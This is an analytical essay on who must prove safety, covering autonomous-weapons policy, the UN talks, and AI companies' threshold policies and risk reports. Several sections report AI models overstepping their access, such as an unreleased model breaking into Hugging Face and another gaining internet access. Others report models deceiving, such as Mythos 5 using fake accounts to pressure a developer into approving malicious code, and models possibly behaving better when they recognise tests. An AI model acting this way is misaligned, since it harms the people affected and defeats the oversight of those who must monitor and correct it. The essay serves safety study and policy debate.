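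These requirements date from January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The memorandum does not abolish the two senior reviews, but it does not protect them either. It calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct, but also for faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers". Yearly revision is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives officials who find the evidence too hard to produce a chance each year to ask that less be required.

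A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would limit the risks if the revision compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In effect, he asked the Pentagon to justify weakening the directive's requirements for justification. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego wanted answers by 26 June and that the department has said little about how it applies the directive.

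Congress has mostly encouraged autonomous weapons while asking for safeguards. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that stress human judgment and responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are now working to short deadlines to set it up. An Autonomous Warfare Command will presumably want such weapons, so it is more important that someone else judges the evidence for them.

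### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer a different phrase, "meaningful human control", which a British campaign group proposed in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered one of the more precise definitions in 2018. By their definition, a weapon is under meaningful human control if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and if at least one of those people understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for what it does.

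By this definition, an officer could control a weapon without approving each shot, while an officer who approved every shot in two seconds might not control it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington warned about something like the second case. A military that relies on human control should therefore be able to show that its officers reject bad targets, for instance by planting some in exercises.

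British doctrine combines the two vocabularies. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, one document requires "appropriate human oversight" and another refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Because "appropriate" and "meaningful" are both open to interpretation, a defence ministry has plenty of room to decide that its own weapons comply.

### The Red Cross and Article 36

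The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended a more specific treaty in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of attacks. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require a person who can supervise them and step in.

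This proposal treats the two views differently. A manufacturer could escape the first ban by showing that its weapon is predictable, but no evidence would lift the ban on attacking people. A weapon that attacks tanks may kill the people inside, so the distinction between people and objects does not follow the dignity argument exactly. It is practical, though, because inspectors and soldiers can tell a tank from a pedestrian. Some civilians would also be safer if machines attacked only objects, whatever one thinks about dignity.

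Existing law requires a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

Article 36 puts the duty on the right party, since only the state has the weapon and its test results. But the state also decides whether its own weapon complies, and need not publish the result or let anyone contest it. The article sets no standard of proof and no rule for cases where the lawyers can't tell whether the weapon would comply. One could argue that a state that is still unsure has not "determined" anything and must wait, but a defence ministry can just as easily treat the lack of a clear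 violation as permission. Relatively few states are known to carry out these reviews systematically, which weakens Anderson and Waxman's case for relying on them.

### Why the evidence is hard to get

If an army tests a weapon on 3,000 realistic scenes and it never picks an unlawful target, its error rate on similar scenes is probably below one in 1,000, by the rule of three. But combat will differ from the tests because the enemy will adapt to the weapon. Once enemy soldiers learn that it ignores ambulances, they may ride in them, and if the army changes the software in response, real ambulances are in danger. A medical triage tool doesn't have this problem, because the symptoms of a heart attack don't change in response to the tool.

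An enemy may also want the weapon to fail. Gallego warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately trigger friendly fire or civilian deaths so that host countries would restrict American bases. An error that occurs in one scene out of 1,000 is then no longer rare, because an enemy who finds that scene can stage it repeatedly.

The directive deals with this by requiring tests against opponents who adapt, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Both are good requirements, but they conflict with relying on a count of clean cases. Each quick repair produces a version with no record of its own, and during a war there may be only days to test it.

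Even after an attack, people may not agree on whether the weapon made an error. Doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a heart attack, but investigators may never establish whether a dead man was a fighter, a cook for the fighters or a farmer. Governments also disagree about how much help to an armed group makes someone a lawful target. The army that fired often decides how to classify the dead, and the enemy often controls the ground where the bodies are. A weapon's developers could make it appear highly accurate by counting every adult man it killed as a fighter.

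The remaining records are mostly secret, sometimes for good reason, because publishing a weapon's mistakes would show an enemy how to cause them. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim that the weapon attacks the wrong people less often than soldiers do, and there is little reliable data on how often soldiers do so. A government could let experts with security clearance from outside the military, including some who oppose the weapon, examine the records.

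Evidence is harder to get for some weapons than for others. A military can record what a naval defence system would have shot at, and later establish fairly well whether each object was a missile. It could also record which vehicles a system would have targeted in drone footage, then have officers judge those choices alongside human ones without knowing which were the machine's. For a weapon that hunts individual fighters in a city, even a patient and honest military might not learn enough. Someone who thinks evidence could rebut the case against autonomous weapons could therefore oppose that weapon for as long as someone who thinks no evidence could ever be enough.

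### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two views also matter in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, the government then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court.

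The company's refusal, at least on weapons, was based on the limits of current AI, though people sometimes describe it as a stand against killer robots in principle. In a statement in February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to run them. He offered to help with research to make it so. This is the rebuttable view, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon. The statement did not specify how reliable the AI would have to be, so the Pentagon could not have known what would change the company's mind.

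The Pentagon said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to letting a supplier decide. That objection has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and the directive already requires senior officials to judge whether a weapon is reliable. But those officials can waive the review, and a few months later the White House ordered the directive rewritten. Anthropic also knows a good deal about how its own model fails. Requiring the company to share its evidence of those failures and the government to answer it in writing would have addressed both points better than a blacklist.

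The June memorandum instead required agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or block its use. A commander would have a legitimate complaint if a company disabled a weapon during battle. But the clause also removes a check that a developer might use if it discovered a dangerous fault, and the memorandum does not require anyone to show that the military's own checks would catch the fault.

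The definition of an autonomous weapon is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon directive's definitions need only an update. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover all the software used from finding a target to attacking it. If Claude ranked 500 targets and an officer approved them all in an hour, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definitions, because an operator had selected the targets. It would need no senior review, even though the officer had only about seven seconds for each target.

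### The UN talks

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most parties wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian's report, says that more than 100 states favoured new law and names seven, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, that led a push to finish negotiations within a year.

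A majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028 but did not get them, according to Løvold (2026), a treaty supporter, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. During the last night, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three in the morning. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that talks will continue until 2028.

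Because decisions require consensus, the states that want a new rule bear the burden of persuading every other party, including those that are building the weapons. Until they do, each government decides for itself whether its weapons comply with existing law. An earlier draft stated this burden explicitly, providing for new rules only "where necessary". A smaller group of states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

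### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement.

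Even if both governments had written it down, "involved" would be a low bar, because an officer who switches on a weapon and leaves it running for a month is involved. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower commitment, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts. Because that commitment names one decision, it is possible to say what would break it. Neither government has yet said in writing which other military decisions a person must make, or what a general would have to prove before leaving one of them to a machine.

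## AI companies' safety policies and the duty to rule out danger

Anthropic has not specified how reliable its AI would have to be before it could run autonomous weapons. For several other dangers, Anthropic and OpenAI have published which model capabilities would lead them to take stricter precautions. These policies began in 2023 as voluntary promises, though California now requires large developers to publish similar policies.

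### How a threshold policy works

Under its safety policy, an AI company names a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At Critical, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

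Once a model is over a threshold, the company bears the burden of proving that its safeguards are good enough. Deciding what to do is harder when testers can't tell whether the model is over the threshold. If they think there is a 30% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon, a policy of acting when danger is shown lets the company release it without extra safeguards, while a policy of acting unless danger is ruled out requires them. As in the hospital example, if the standard of proof is strict, the choice of policy determines the outcome unless the testers are nearly certain.

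Such uncertainty is common because of how the tests work. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses surely can't guide a novice through making one. If it answers them all, the test no longer shows whether it could. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning its models now score too well for the results to be informative. A company can therefore lose a simple way of ruling out danger long before it has any proof of danger.

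### Acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The safeguards, which Anthropic called provisional, made the model harder to steal and blocked more requests about such weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make one. It added the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online, as having High capability in biology, again without definitive evidence. In its governance framework, OpenAI cites such decisions as an example of a safety margin, but describes them as past practice rather than a requirement.

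This approach is justified because unnecessary safeguards would only mean that some biologists had harmless questions refused and the company spent money on security, while leaving out necessary ones could kill thousands of people. Even if leaving out necessary safeguards were only 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the company should add them whenever the chance of a dangerous capability is above 1%.

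But classifying a model as dangerous protects people only if the safeguards work. According to the same commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards that it had not noticed for eleven months.

Precaution is far more disruptive at the Critical threshold, where the rule is to stop developing the model. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was preparing, might be Critical for hacking. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It was still holding its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It moved work on Astra into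 more secure environments and let the parts that met its new requirements continue.

This was an expensive response to a danger that nobody had yet proved, but it was not a halt. OpenAI's new requirements may have been the Critical standard that its framework calls for, but OpenAI did not identify them as such in its announcement. It said that the framework would change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports OpenAI's view that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. That may well be true, but when a company revises a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company ever had to meet a burden of proof. In its original 2023 framework, OpenAI had committed to developing a model further only if the model scored "high" or below after safeguards.

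OpenAI's other problem that summer shows the danger of waiting for proof that a model is unsafe. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. In effect, OpenAI had assumed the model was safe to leave unwatched until someone showed otherwise. The company has since adopted the opposite default for its most serious kind of alert, after which it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can quickly establish that the alarm was false.

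### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that roughly doubles the rate of progress in AI research. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct problems with each new model, though it is not dangerous in itself.

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

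In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

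Nobody could have used figures like these to prove or rule out a speed-up above two. The threshold would have stayed uncrossed under a rule that required proof before acting, but would have been triggered months earlier under a rule that required action unless danger was ruled out. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

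Acting on expectations makes sense for a warning threshold. One of the two tests for OpenAI's Critical self-improvement threshold instead requires a generation of progress to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. After three months at that speed, OpenAI would have made fifteen months' worth of 2024 progress while waiting for confirmation. The other test, a research agent better than any human scientist, is meant to give earlier warning. Outsiders can't check a company's expectations, however. If Anthropic had expected slower progress, it could have judged the threshold unmet on the same evidence.

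### What the pause commitment did

Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. It still publishes risk reports arguing that its models are safe enough, so it has kept something like a burden of production, but it no longer commits to stopping unilaterally if those arguments are inadequate.

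Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone may achieve little. If a rival would train an equally dangerous model three months later, a pause delays the harm by three months and hands the lead to a company that may be less careful. This is a serious point, but every company can make the same argument about the others, and if all of them accept it, none ever has to stop.

The advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among the reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. He also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker policy for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other decisions that had cost the company money. Flexibility can also allow more caution.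 Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. But nobody outside Anthropic can now point to a result that would oblige it to stop unilaterally.

### Eight claims about misalignment

The fullest public attempt by a company to meet its own burden of proof is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. A long part of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The worry is that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The two most capable models it covers are Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The argument has eight claims:

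1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without Anthropic noticing.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that is unknown and appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened a catastrophe, Anthropic would be likely to prevent it.
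6. If unknown pervasive misalignment did, Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could come about.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Claim 1 supports most of the others, because Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it would have seen signs of trouble if there were any. To use invented numbers, suppose that if claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of dangerous hidden misalignment and a 10% chance that Anthropic would fail to stop it, for a total risk of 0.1%. If claim 1 is false, suppose those chances are 20% and 80%, for a total of 16%. A 5% chance that claim 1 is false then raises the overall risk from 0.1% to about 0.9%, and nearly nine tenths of that comes from the case where claim 1 is false. Showing only that claim 1 is unlikely to be false is therefore a low standard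 when so much of the argument depends on it.

**Claim 2** relies on Anthropic's judgment that its models' known misbehaviour comes from trying too hard to finish a task. The evidence was incomplete because Anthropic had not reviewed the records of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) when it published the report, and in September it was still planning to do so. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 used fake accounts in that test to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

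**Claim 3** has four supporting arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates two of the four as making misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all of them that it is "very unlikely". This is legitimate if the arguments are independent, since four independent reasons that each cut the odds by a factor of three would together cut them by a factor of 81. But at least some of these reasons assume that misalignment would have been noticeable, so they could fail together, and the true factor might be much closer to three. In the experiments, the deliberately misaligned models were easy to spot, which is reassuring only if accidental misalignment would look similar.

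**Claim 4** relies on much the same evidence, which is weaker here because a model that misbehaves only in rare situations can pass many tests. Anthropic therefore also argues that current models could not carry out every step of a catastrophic plan.

Claims 5 and 6 are about stopping harm in time. Anthropic expects that a model would need more than one attempt to cause most kinds of harm, so someone would probably notice. This is less reassuring when the harm is irreversible. Anthropic is candid in making only a modest claim about pervasive misalignment, but the argument about the worst case therefore depends mainly on claim 3.

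Claims 7 and 8 are meant to cover whatever the other claims leave out. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, but even a careful list can miss one, as the insulin pump's safety case missed allergic reactions. Anthropic thinks sabotage by people is unlikely because it would be difficult and few would have a motive. That is plausible for an ordinary employee, but less so for a hostile government.

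Anthropic itself lists several of these weaknesses. Among them, it says that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that dangerous traits may appear suddenly in larger models. It rated the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

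The last criticism seems the most damaging. If a method would give the answer "low" whether or not the risk was low, that answer is no evidence that the risk is low. METR's reason for agreeing is an inability argument, which gets weaker as models become more capable, so Anthropic can't rely on much of this result in its next report.

METR had reached a similar verdict in an earlier review of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated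 a field of research.

METR filled the gap in Anthropic's case itself. That is a correct way to estimate risk, since a reviewer should use everything it knows, but it is a lenient way to enforce a burden of proof, because Anthropic lost nothing by leaving the gap. By contrast, the researchers who assessed solo flying for Europe's aviation regulator reported that the manufacturers had not supplied enough evidence, and the proposal stalled.

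### What outsiders could see and publish

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

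Access improved soon afterwards. In September Amodei had promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called on other companies to do the same. For its November study of research speed, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, though Lorica notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

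That is reasonable to keep from competitors, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. But withholding it also means that the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

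Preparing evidence for outside reviewers can expose gaps before the reviewers read it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth case. The company found those records in August while collecting material to share with METR. A much wider search then found no other cases as serious.

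### Models that may recognise a test

Unlike a triage tool, an advanced AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. METR (2026) made this possibility its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, and Anthropic now lists it among the limitations of its own argument.

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that their tests would expose such a model 95% of the time if it couldn't tell the tests from real use. A clean result then reduces the 10% to about 0.6%. But if there is an 80% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the tests and behave well, a clean result reduces it only to about 8%. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, because even if they caught every misaligned model that didn't recognise them, the figure would still be about 8%. The rule of three fails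 for the same reason, because 30,000 clean cases are little evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks a case is real.

Good test results are also hard to interpret when models can recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic and AISI agree that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may only have been more aware of the test. Cotra raises the related possibility that companies may have trained their models to do well on published measures of alignment without making them safer.

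The *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses models that hide what they can do. If OpenAI can't get a model to show its full ability, it should assume a cautious upper limit in place of the test score. This works for capabilities, because a company can assume the worst and add safeguards, but it works less well for intentions. If a company presumed the worst about a model's intentions and required tests to prove otherwise, no model could rebut that presumption in practice. Until better evidence of intentions exists, the case for a capable model has to rest largely on limits to what it can access and on people noticing what it does.

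### Fewer people checking more code

Those people are becoming scarcer relative to the work. Anthropic lists reviews of proposed changes to its code among the barriers to harm. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. In an October securities filing, the company reported that the share was over 90% in September and that daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times their 2024 level. An engineer who spent one hour a day reading code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace.

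Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review AI's work instead of writing code line by line. People either read most of the code much less closely or use software to review it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk Claude poses.

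Some reliance on AI reviewers is unavoidable and probably good. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged records. A person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years. But a model that checks code written by the same model, or a closely related one, may miss the same faults, and in the worst case would share the same aims. A company that relies on such a reviewer should be able to show how many planted faults it catches, and how many it misses that a person would have caught.

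Human review at Anthropic has been diluted, much as care is when a hospital keeps the same nurse but doubles the number of patients, though on a far larger scale. Nobody had to propose removing the review, and the threshold policy doesn't require anyone to justify the dilution. The policy requires tests of what a new model can do, so the attention each change receives can fall for a year without triggering anything.

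### A safety case before training continues

Companies' early policies mostly applied to finished models about to be released. After the Hugging Face incident, that looked too late, since a model can do damage while the company is still training and testing it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case like those nuclear operators write, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

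The word "continuing" means that the run stops if nobody writes the documents. This makes caution the default at a stage where the older policy intervened only for Critical models. It is less clear what the documents must prove. A duty to write something down is a burden of production, and a company could meet it by thoroughly documenting safeguards that don't work.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the arrangement that followed. During research, the company keeps a model in a contained environment. It reviews the model before staff can use it, and at that stage tests its alignment and watches it closely. It reviews the model again before release, when it also has to protect against misuse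 by the public. This resembles California's permits for driverless cars, except that OpenAI issues its own permits. The stages are in a sensible order, because staff who use a model daily may find faults that the tests missed. But staff may also give the model access to the company's code and systems, so use by staff is not automatically safer than release.

### The proposal of 30 November

OpenAI has since asked for such rules to apply to everyone. In a post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis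 on ai-today.org.

This would put the burden of proof on the developer and restore a consequence for failing to meet it. It would also address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause commitment, because a company that paused would know its rivals faced the same test. But that assurance depends on the rivals taking part, and a company that stayed out would gain from the others' caution.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to determine when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to measure but has no direct connection to any particular danger. Reviewers could therefore use it to decide when to examine a model, but they would need other evidence to judge whether what they find is acceptable.

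The proposal does not specify the first threshold, what evidence would pass the monitoring check, who would review that evidence, or who could order a pause. The lack of a standard for that evidence is probably the most urgent gap, given how models may behave when tested. Two companies could study the same model and honestly disagree about whether people can monitor it, and under the current proposal, the one that wanted to continue could.

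## When precautionary defaults help decisions and when they distort them

OpenAI's November proposal would make developers show that their safeguards are adequate before they build more capable AI. Environmental lawyers have argued for decades over the precautionary principle, which likewise calls for protection before proof of harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and finds versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. These versions range from a near-truism to a rule that would stop almost anything.

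### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This leaves open who has to prove what. In the hospital, it would mean only that the board can't dismiss the senior nurse's worry about the triage tool just because nobody has proved the tool dangerous.

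The Wingspread statement, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, is much stronger. It calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Sunstein points out that the effect of this burden depends on what the proponent has to show. In the strictest version that the legal scholar Richard Stewart identified, regulators ban an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk". A milder version lets the activity go ahead with the best available safety technology. The strict rule would prevent the tool from acting alone, while the milder one would allow it if the hospital used the best available alarms and audits.

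The weak form is worth stating, though it may sound obvious, because some people do demand certainty. Sunstein cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. Gardiner (2004) adds that uncertainty about the climate means warming could turn out much worse than the models predict, as well as milder. Similarly, a board that doesn't know a tool's error rate has no reason to assume that the rate is low.

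### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. Requiring long trials for new drugs protects people from bad ones, but patients who need a good one may die waiting. The US plan to cut arsenic in drinking water might have saved between about five and more than a hundred lives a year, at a cost of over $200 million. But the head of the environmental agency worried that the expense would close local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic.

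The hospital is in the same position. If the board drops the nurse, the tool may send someone with a heart attack to the waiting room. If it keeps the nurse, a very sick patient may get worse while waiting for confirmation. A second nurse at the desk would have to come from a ward, where somebody else might die. The board can't rule out any of these deaths, so a rule against unproven dangers would forbid all three arrangements.

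Sunstein thinks the strong form of the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they pay more attention to dangers they can easily imagine. For example, people readily picture a heart attack in the waiting room, but hardly anyone pictures a patient deteriorating during a routine check.

Sunstein's objection is convincing against any rule under which one possible harm is enough for a ban. He is criticizing a rule that sets a minimal threshold for raising a danger and applies something like a presumption of strict control once someone raises it. His objection is much weaker against a burden of proof with a reasonable standard. A department head who only has to show non-inferiority can meet that burden, and the comparison includes delays if the board measures them.

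### Gardiner's and Steel's replies

In 2006 Gardiner proposed limiting the strong principle to cases where it makes sense. As Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes the proposal, people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when four conditions hold:

- they know nothing about the probabilities of the outcomes;
- the precaution is sure to avoid a catastrophe;
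- it costs very little;
- every alternative might end in catastrophe.

This avoids the paralysis, but very few human checks would qualify. The triage nurse costs $200,000 a year and misses some errors, and the board knows something about the probabilities. Human review of an AI company's code comes closer to meeting the first and last conditions, because the worst outcome could be catastrophic and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. But reading all the code would be very expensive, and the reviewers might still miss the sabotage.

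Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules would give the same answer. The conditions therefore offer no guidance when a precaution requires giving something up, which is when people disagree. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticises Gardiner on different grounds, arguing that the varied precautions people take in navigation fit our intuitions better and can't be ranked from weak to strong.

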